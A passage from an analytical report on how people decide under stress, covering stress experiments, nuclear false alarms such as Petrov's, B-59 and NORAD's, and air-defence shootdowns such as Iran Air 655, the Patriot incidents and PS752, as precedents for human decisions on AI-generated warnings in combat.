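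*The fog of war* adds that the losses would probably be greater in actual combat, a reasonable guess that the team did not measure. Other exercises produced less uniform results. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers*, a review of underfed troops, found several reports of impaired thinking after hard training, but also studies in which thinking stayed the same or improved. In one of these, four days of field training with severe food shortage had no effect on shooting. A forecaster can safely expect errors from people who have hardly slept for three days, but can't assume that everyone will decline as much after a hard week.

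### Narrow attention and the first familiar pattern

In interviews, the men in the telephone experiment described how their attention had narrowed. One could not remove a screwed-down panel because he did not think to use the screwdriver on the shelf beside him. Others read the instructions again and again but kept thinking about the injured man. Scores on an earlier vocabulary test did not predict how well the men did, so their reading ability was not the problem.

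Narrowed attention can also help. Most of the men said they grew calmer once they started working on the wires and forgot everything else. But an operator who concentrates on one radar track may handle it very well and still miss an airliner crossing the next part of the screen.

People under pressure may also stop comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein developed his recognition-primed decision model in the 1980s, largely from interviews with experienced fire commanders. The commanders seldom compared several courses of action. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, which brought a usual response to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they did it; otherwise they adjusted it or considered the next response that came to mind.

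Skilled people often decide by matching a situation to patterns they have learned, and this often works well. A fire commander who compared five plans while a building burned would do worse. Klein's evidence comes mostly from people's accounts of their own decisions, which may make those decisions seem more orderly than they were. Even so, a forecaster can use the model by looking for which patterns a person has learned and which one the situation resembles.

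Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, agreed in 2009 that intuition should be trusted only where events follow regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them. Fire commanders see many fires and soon find out whether they were right. An officer who reviews targets from a new AI system may never learn which ones were wrong, and an enemy can deliberately make a false target look familiar.

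Once people have decided what is happening, they may interpret later information to fit. US Navy investigators suspected this error after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Navy then funded years of research into decisions under stress. In a milder example from the telephone experiment, one man persuaded himself that the intercom messages were meant for somebody else, and he kept sitting there even after the voice told him to telephone for help.

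Some people do nothing because they freeze. Martin and colleagues, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, draw on interviews with airline pilots, a simulator experiment and accident reports to suggest that freezing and denial after a severe fright may be more common than the aviation community realises. If an operator on the loop freezes, the weapon fires, because it proceeds unless the operator stops it.

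### Memory after an interrogation

US military survival schools train people to endure capture. Instructors hold students in a mock prison camp, deprive them of food and sleep, and interrogate them. Students know that it is training, but instructors may slap them, punch them in the stomach or slam them against a wall. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) reports that students' stress hormones rise higher than those of pilots landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time. A harsh enough ordeal can therefore frighten people without deceiving them, although Berkun's team had come to think that deception was necessary.

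The best comparison of high and low stress is *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004), a study of 509 people at a survival school. Each went through one harsh and one milder interrogation of about 40 minutes, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New resource study finds high risk of error in eyewitness identification* gives the results of identification tests a day later. In a line-up, 30 per cent correctly identified the interrogator from the harsh session and 62 per cent the one from the milder session. When they saw photographs one at a time, the figures were 49 and 76 per cent.

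Changing the testing method changed the success rates by 14 to 19 percentage points, but it changed the gap between harsh and mild sessions by only five points, from 32 to 27. These results therefore support forecasts of how much pressure shifts the success rate better than forecasts of the rate itself.

The 2013 experiment tested whether false information could change the memories of 861 students. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed some of them a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them and asked whether "your interrogator" had given them food or a blanket. These students later looked at nine photographs, none of which showed their real interrogator. Of this group, 91 per cent wrongly identified someone, usually the man in the misleading photograph, compared with 53 per cent of students who had received no false information. Among students asked a leading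 question about a telephone in the interrogation room, 98 per cent accepted that there had been one.

Since every student had been through the harsh interrogation, this experiment cannot show whether stress made them easier to mislead. It does show that memory of a terrifying event can still change a day or two later. After an engagement, investigators should therefore interview crew members before they have talked to each other or watched a replay, and should check their accounts against recorded data.

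Researchers still disagree about how much stress itself harms memory. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory*, from 2004, put the average effect on accuracy at −0.31. On the usual scale for effect sizes, this would place the average stressed witness at about the 38th percentile of unstressed ones. In a later survey, *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, 95 per cent of eyewitness researchers agreed that very high stress makes testimony less accurate, compared with 81 per cent of researchers on basic memory processes. *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, a recent commentary, concludes that the evidence supports no strong generalisation about stress during an event, because it can impair memory, improve it or make no reliable difference, depending on the conditions. The survival-school results are still good evidence about extreme stress combined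 with hunger and lost sleep, but they are a poor basis for predicting what an operator who is busy and physically safe will remember.

### Why one curve is not enough

Textbooks often summarise the effects of stress with the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an upside-down U. Performance improves as a person becomes more alert, reaches a peak and then declines as alertness turns into panic. In its simplest form:

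performance = best performance − k × (arousal − ideal arousal)²

Arousal is how alert or agitated a person is, and k sets how quickly performance falls as arousal moves away from its ideal level. Harder tasks are supposed to have a lower ideal level, so a frightened sailor could still run but not do mental arithmetic.

In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson put mice in front of a white box and a black box, gave them an electric shock if they entered the black one, and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn to avoid it. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes looked more alike, the mice learned fastest with a moderate shock.

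*Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* (2005) points out that some groups contained only two mice and that the paper had no statistical analysis. *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U* objects that learning by mice under compulsion is only tangentially related to human performance under stress. It also rejects the idea that a single quantity, arousal, explains the different effects of stress. Lost sleep makes people drowsy and fear makes them agitated, which would put the two at opposite ends of the curve, but a tired and frightened officer does not end up at the ideal point in the middle.

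The curve is also too flexible to forecast with, because it can be made to fit any result afterwards. If a crew does better under attack, its members must have been below their ideal level of agitation, and if they do worse, they must have been above it. To predict the result, a forecaster would need to know each person's ideal level for that task and how agitated the attack would make them. Berkun's team did find in 1962 that the men's performance was not related to their feelings in a straight line. Doubling the fear therefore need not double the damage to performance, but this finding alone does not show how much fear it takes before performance suffers.

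### Choosing people in advance

The Army hoped to identify good fighters before a battle. In 1953 Berkun's organisation studied 300 front-line infantrymen in Korea whom post-battle interviews had identified as either extremely effective or extremely ineffective. The effective men were on average more intelligent and socially mature, had more experience of sport and business, and came from more stable families. But the study left out the ordinary soldiers in between, which makes such differences look more useful for prediction than they are. It also tested the men after they had fought. The rope bridges were part of an attempt to check the findings on new men, but they did not produce the stress the check required.

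Later studies have found some links between personal traits or abilities and performance under stress. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*, tested 53 soldiers and found that scores on an ordinary face-memory test were associated with how accurately they identified someone they had met during a harsh interrogation, though both tasks draw on the same narrow skill. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* links tactical decisions to personality, resilience, aerobic fitness and mental ability, again in a simulation. Other plausible predictors have failed. In the 2013 misinformation experiment, how detached from reality people had felt under stress was unrelated to how easily false information misled them.

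Even a fairly good test would be a weak guide to how one person will perform under fire. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance under fire, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half under fire, compared with 50 by chance. An armed force that selects thousands of operators would still benefit from those ten extra people in every 100.

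### Training under stress

Berkun's 1964 result suggests that experience protects people against fear, but soldiers who cope badly may also leave the army sooner, which would make experience look more protective than it is. Experience gave much less protection against exhaustion, since the Ranger officers' performance also declined severely. It did not protect the survival-school students' memories either, even though they had been training to resist propaganda. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* reports strong agreement among experts against the popular idea that acute stress affects police officers less than other people.

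Training is most useful if it carries over to situations that nobody rehearsed. In 1959, Berkun's colleague Howard McFann asked whether people respond in the same general way to many kinds of stress, in which case one treatment might work for all of them, or differently to each. Driskell, Johnston and Salas found in 2001 that the benefits of stress training lasted when people faced an unfamiliar source of stress or an unfamiliar task. Their experiment supports varied training for operators, but it took place in a laboratory, under pressures far milder than combat. It does not show that an operator who stays calm under noise and a short deadline will also stay calm when a missile is approaching.

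There is even less evidence about national leaders. None of these experiments involved anyone with authority to start a nuclear war, and few leaders have had anything like a soldier's stress training. The Human Resources Research Office, which also ran Berkun's experiments, described people's probable response to the trauma of nuclear battle as "largely unknown" in a report for the Army.

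## What do nuclear crises and false alarms tell us?

Faulty equipment has several times come close to convincing officers that nuclear missiles were on their way, which no psychologist could ethically do. The people on duty had little time, and real weapons stood ready. Their decisions are probably the closest precedent for a commander or leader who receives an AI-generated warning of attack. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, but how much that should reassure a forecaster depends on what each person saw, what they had the power to do and why they waited.

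### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow showed an American intercontinental missile heading for the Soviet Union, and later four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to watch the data from a new network of early-warning satellites and report any attack to his superiors. He judged the warning was false. Investigators later traced it to sunlight on high clouds, which the system had mistaken for missile launches.

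Every minute that Petrov waited for better evidence reduced the time his leaders would have had to respond. He later gave several reasons for his doubts. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense. He did not fully trust the new satellites, and the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast. Ground radar also showed nothing, but it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so it would have shown nothing early in a real attack either. Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He also thought that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have reported a launch.

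Many retellings claim more than this. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, states that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching. But Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear security, counts at least three layers of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre, and thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching. Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Accounts also differ on whether Petrov notified his superiors at the time. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in an interview for Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), called the evidence for the episode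 "a little bit unreliable".

### Submarine B-59, 1962

In October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Valentin Savitsky, the captain of one of them, B-59, may be the only person in these cases who had a nuclear weapon within reach and thought he was under attack.

The US Navy hunted the submarine for days and set off small explosions to signal that it should surface. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard. In his 1997 Moscow talk, *Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he said the temperature inside the submarines was 50°C, and above 60°C in the hottest compartments. Sailors fainted, drinking water ran short and carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal limit. Radio contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through fragments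 of American public broadcasts.

On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries, and US warships surrounded it. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired their cannon. The instructions given to Savitsky, the captain, allowed him to use conventional weapons if the navy's commander ordered it or if someone attacked the submarine, so he had to judge whether the cannon fire was an attack. In Arkhipov's account, a searchlight blinded Savitsky just before the firing began, and he physically could not give an order. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the cannon fire was going past the submarine. Arkhipov mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when complaining about a newspaper headline, and he did not describe any part he had played.

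The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, pieced together a more alarming sequence from other submariners' accounts. Savitsky thought that war had started, ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

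The witnesses for this version were poorly placed to know what happened. Ryurik Ketov, who described the blocked stairway in 2012, had commanded a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, who first made the story public in interviews in 1995, served on B-59 but did not see the exchange on the tower, and neither did two shipmates who later supported him. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention it, which the Archive takes as a sign that they meant to keep it secret. Radchenko finds the evidence unconvincing because all of it is oral history. He had hoped that files Russia declassified in 2022 would help, but they contained nothing on Arkhipov. He accepts that this does not disprove the story.

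Neither Arkhipov's own talk nor the Archive's reconstruction describes the vote in the best-known version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and he alone refused. Savitsky's panic is plausible because former comrades reported it despite having every reason to protect him, but nobody can know whether he would have fired. Luck played a part in both accounts, through a well-timed searchlight in one and a blocked stairway in the other.

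### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed the live screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the transmission lasted three minutes and that it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and it appeared at four command posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board.

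The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but they still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as their instructions required on any indication of attack. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly landed. The false displays were caused by a faulty chip that was replacing zeros with 2s in NORAD's routine messages.

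Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The absence of sensor signals was easy to notice because, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the same boards displayed the sensor signals and the computer's totals. Even so, the alarm took 32 minutes to end. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

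In another alarm the missiles were real. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed as if it might reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the emergency call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. The warning equipment was not at fault, so the officers had to wait and see where the missiles went.

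No president had to make a decision during these false alarms. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and by then US war plans included an option to launch while an attack was under way. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, described the incident that came closest to a presidential decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

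Gates heard this story from Brzezinski, and the date of the call is uncertain. The Archive assigned it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the reported time of the call. If the story is roughly true, the adviser closest to the president had made up his mind before the correction came.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. According to Kimball, President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system while officers tracked the rocket. It flew away from Russia and fell into the sea.

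Yeltsin is the only head of state in these cases who apparently learned of an alarm while it was still going on. He had good reasons to doubt it, since there was only one rocket and relations with Washington were fairly friendly. His own statement is weak evidence of how close he came to considering a launch, because his army was doing badly in Chechnya and he had an interest in appearing firmly in command.

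### Thirteen days in October

President John F. Kennedy had much longer to decide during the Cuban missile crisis. When he learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. After days of argument they settled on a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to back down. Kennedy announced it on 22 October.

The delay mattered more than the Americans knew. According to Radchenko, they were unaware that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which the local commander might have used against an invasion. When Khrushchev realised Kennedy was about to speak, he cabled the commander not to use any nuclear weapons. An air strike in the first days might have started the fighting before that order went out. The settlement also took time to negotiate. According to the history website Bunk, Khrushchev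 withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy's own plans were a poor guide to what he would do. On 23 October he and his advisers agreed that if a missile site in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, US aircraft would destroy the site. On 27 October a site did shoot one down, killing the pilot, but Kennedy decided to wait.

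The extra time may not fully explain this restraint, because Kennedy also faced a different problem. Nobody told him that warheads were in the air, and his analysts could study photographs for hours. We cannot separate these influences by studying one crisis, but we may be able to by simulating launch decisions.

### What ten quiet alarms can prove

Many people draw a simple conclusion from this history: officers and leaders held back in every previous alarm, so they will hold back in the next one. Suppose there had been ten alarms, all alike and none influencing another, and none had led to a launch. If each had the same chance *p* of causing one, the probability of ten quiet alarms would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest value of *p* that would still produce such a run at least one time in 20 is the 95 per cent upper bound:

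upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten alarms without a launch are therefore compatible with any chance of launch from almost zero to 26 per cent per alarm. Ten cases are too few to narrow that range much, and the calculation does not favour the higher figure.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. According to figures Hart and Goldwater obtained, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about events such as natural heat sources that the satellites picked up, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers. None reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

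| Alarms counted | Number without a launch | Upper bound for each alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing full-scale attack (November 1979) | 1 | 95% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| The imaginary ten | 10 | 26% |
| Conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2% |
| Routine conferences | 3,703 | 0.08% |

A forecaster could present any of these rows as the historical record. The larger numbers are reassuring only because they include events that hardly anyone mistook for an attack. The American figures include only one alarm that looked completely real, so they rule out almost nothing about such alarms.

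The cases are also dissimilar because the people involved had different powers. Petrov could only report, and the duty officers in 1980 could start bomber engines but not order a nuclear attack, so none of them could have directly caused a launch. If the reports about B-59 are true, Savitsky faced a real choice about using a nuclear weapon, but he was misreading an encounter with American forces, not a computer's warning.

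The alarms were also not independent. The same component caused the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 and a six-second one on 28 May. If the hypothetical ten included those three, counting them as one would leave eight and raise the bound to 31 per cent. Each alarm also affected the next, because officers who had seen a false attack on Tuesday 3 June had good reason to distrust another on Friday 6 June, and engineers altered the equipment in between.

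Historians disagree about which events were close calls. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The World describes a secret US review which concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. The historian Simon Miles has since argued from Eastern bloc archives that the exercise never brought the two sides close to war. The episode therefore shows Soviet leaders holding back while seriously afraid only if the review was right, since on Miles's account they had no decision to make.

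### Whose stories survive

The record would look much the same if only luck, rather than sound judgement, had prevented war. If each of these alarms had a one in four chance of causing a full nuclear war, ten in a row would still pass without one about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰), and those are the cases in which the most people would survive to study the record. This argument has limits, because a single torpedo fired at a destroyer might have started a smaller war that many people would have survived to study. No such war happened, which is some evidence that the risk was not enormous.

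Ordinary selection bias is a more practical problem. The Petrov and B-59 stories became public in the 1990s, mostly through people who had taken part, and both spread because they have a hero. If Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had dismissed it, few people would know his name, even though that case would be more useful for predicting how leaders behave. Secrecy hides other cases. Outsiders did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

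Petrov also gave his reasons after learning that the alarm was false, so he may have overstated how much his doubts influenced him that night. The American officers' reasons are more trustworthy because they matched how the displays worked and investigators collected them within months.

### Near disasters or working checks

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, sees the American false alarms as organisational failures. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same faults could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He considers such accidents normal in complex systems. He thinks officials learned little from them because they blamed a 46-cent chip or the wrong tape and convinced themselves that the system was foolproof.

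Several details support him. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Its routine test message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so a single fault could turn a test into a warning. The fix engineers installed after the 3 June alarm did not prevent another on 6 June. On 3 June, an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standard procedure, the conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. Soviet observers could have seen the take-off without knowing the reason for it.

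Hart and Goldwater concluded the opposite. They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war and wrote that "the total system worked properly", because people correctly judged the machine's errors. There is evidence for this view too. The warning network was designed to check satellite detections of a missile's engine heat against a radar track of the missile, and this comparison exposed the fault in June 1980. Officers had also learned something since 1979. No fighters took off that June, and the president's airborne command post stayed on the ground. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers.

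The optimistic view better explains what happened in 1980, when the error was crude and the officers could recognise it, but Sagan's view is a better guide to faults that nobody has met yet. The checks worked because the fault affected the computer's messages but not the sensor signals. No alarm in this period tested the checks against an error that affected both. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Restraint can also be a mistake, but a history of false alarms includes no cases where it would have been one.

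### A more believable warning

In nearly all of these cases, the people who held back had a specific reason to doubt the warning. A better system would give them fewer such reasons. If a system detects every real attack, the odds that an alarm is real are:

odds = expected real attacks per year ÷ false alarms per year

NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If we assume, for illustration, two false alarms a year and one real attack in 1,000 years of calm relations, the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 2,000. With a newer system that raises one false alarm in a century, they are 1 to 10. In a grave crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in ten over a year, the odds would be 1 to 20 with the old system and 10 to 1 with the new one, so an officer who dismissed the new system's warning would usually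 be wrong.

The better system could still make an accidental war less likely. It would produce one false alarm a century instead of 200, so the total risk would fall unless each alarm became more than 200 times as likely to cause a launch. But that one false alarm would reach people who had never seen one and had very good reason to believe it. The restraint of officers who were used to a faulty machine is weak evidence of what these people would do.

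An explanation attached to a warning could remove further grounds for doubt. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. Software that combines satellite data, radar and intelligence might describe the five as a limited strike on Soviet command posts, and add that radar would not detect them for another ten minutes. Both statements would be plausible, but both could come from the same error that produced the warning, and the officer could mistake them for independent evidence.

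The same software could also make errors easier to catch. In June 1980 a simple automatic comparison would have shown that the computer was counting 200 missiles while every satellite and radar detected none. Much depends on whether operators still see the separate sensor signals, as they did in 1980, or only the system's conclusion and its reasons. Without those signals, an operator with a vague suspicion has nothing to check it against, and little to tell a leader who has three minutes to decide.

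## What do wartime decisions beside automated air defences show?

None of the nuclear false alarms ended in a launch, but crews of automated air defences have fired in response to mistaken warnings several times. Official investigators have reconstructed one of those shootdowns almost second by second.

Automated air defences are the closest precedent for fast combat alongside machines. Their software tracks approaching objects, and in some systems also classifies them and fires, while the crew has seconds or minutes to agree or intervene. In the cases below, the software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so modern AI may fail in other ways. But the crews were in much the same position as people using AI in combat, because they had to use a machine's output to judge an unseen target before it reached them.

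| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and briefly a military code from elsewhere | A diving Iranian fighter | 3 min 40 s | 290 |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile that homes in on radars | The same | About 60 s | 2 |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The same | Not in the public summary | 1 |
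| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An aircraft coming from the wrong direction | A hostile target | At most five minutes | 176 |

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. In local time, they went as follows:

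- **10:17.** The Airbus took off 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".
- **10:19.** The crew began warning it by radio, first on a military distress frequency and then on a civilian one. Nobody answered.
- **10:20.** An operator saw a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported a possible F-14. One of the ship's two guns jammed.
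- **10:21.** Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
- **10:22.** The aircraft passed the 20-mile point. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar.
- **10:23.** The aircraft came within 15 miles, and a petty officer began reporting that it was descending.
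- **10:24.** Rogers turned the firing key at about ten miles. The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

The tapes showed the Airbus climbing steadily and transmitting a single civilian code throughout. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed his identification equipment at the Airbus as it left the airport, but the equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically. It kept sending identification requests to the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and that day's atmospheric conditions could have allowed a reply to reach the ship.

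Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", their term for unconsciously fitting new data to a settled belief. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out the falling range and his listeners taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. Scenario fulfillment calls for training people to look for contrary evidence, while confusion between range and altitude calls for a better display and stricter radio procedure.

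The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made them. The large screens that Rogers watched could not display altitude.

The case is therefore a poor example of automation bias. Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly, and its designers never claimed that it could identify aircraft types. Rogers relied on trusted colleagues, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

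Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. Even with complete data tapes and the captain's testimony, investigators could not establish which piece of information decided the outcome.

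Fogarty and Crist also measured the decision window differently. Fogarty counted three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first heard of a possible threat. Crist counted less than a minute, because the gunboats had occupied Rogers until the aircraft neared ten miles, when he could no longer wait. Rogers had gained about a minute and a half by not firing at 20 miles, but the extra time did not help because the main new information to reach him was a false report that the aircraft was descending.

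### The view from the USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. The Vincennes had reported it as an F-14, but the captain of the Sides judged it no threat. His reasons were its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and what he had seen before. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

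Three of these reasons would have applied even to a real F-14, so he may have reached the right conclusion without recognising the aircraft as an airliner. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular civilian flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them.

The two captains judged the same aircraft very differently within a minute or so of each other, so the label "F-14" and a short deadline did not determine what an experienced captain would conclude. But the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and only past the Sides, and the Sides was not in a gun battle. Rogers had also taken command of the Sides, which added to his sense of responsibility. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the captain of the Sides would have held fire if he had commanded the Vincennes.

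### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes how Patriot destroyed two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning from a mission when the software of a Patriot air defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly aircraft or a missile. They fired and killed both men aboard. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder,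 the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Central Command also said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules.

As a safeguard, commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before the system fired. Later in the invasion, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order let them fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile in its search area and hit a Navy F-18 instead.

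The Tornado's crew died because soldiers believed a wrong classification. The F-18's pilot died after a similar error, but also because an officer did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would make the system do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and pointed out that both missile crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

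The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such trust suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The operators could not easily have noticed the errors, because their screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

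Their trust had some basis, however. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Refusing to fire at all would have spared two aircraft but left those areas undefended. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, and that luckily no more missiles came.

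### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, five days after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's air defence forces were expecting an American attack. World of Aviation reports that Iran raised its alert level at about 4 a.m., which made the military responsible for clearing civilian flights. The military cleared Flight 752 at 6:10, and the aircraft left Tehran two minutes later.

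The Revolutionary Guard missile unit that shot down Flight PS752 had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the radar. Iran's investigators put the resulting error in direction at 107 degrees, according to AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Canada, which lost 55 citizens, estimated 105 degrees in its own study, the Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. Either error is more than a quarter turn, enough to make an airliner climbing away from the airport look like a target approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

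WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reports that the operator notified his command but fired the first missile without the confirmation Iranian rules required. A second missile followed, but Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that the first did the damage and the second probably had no effect. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard.

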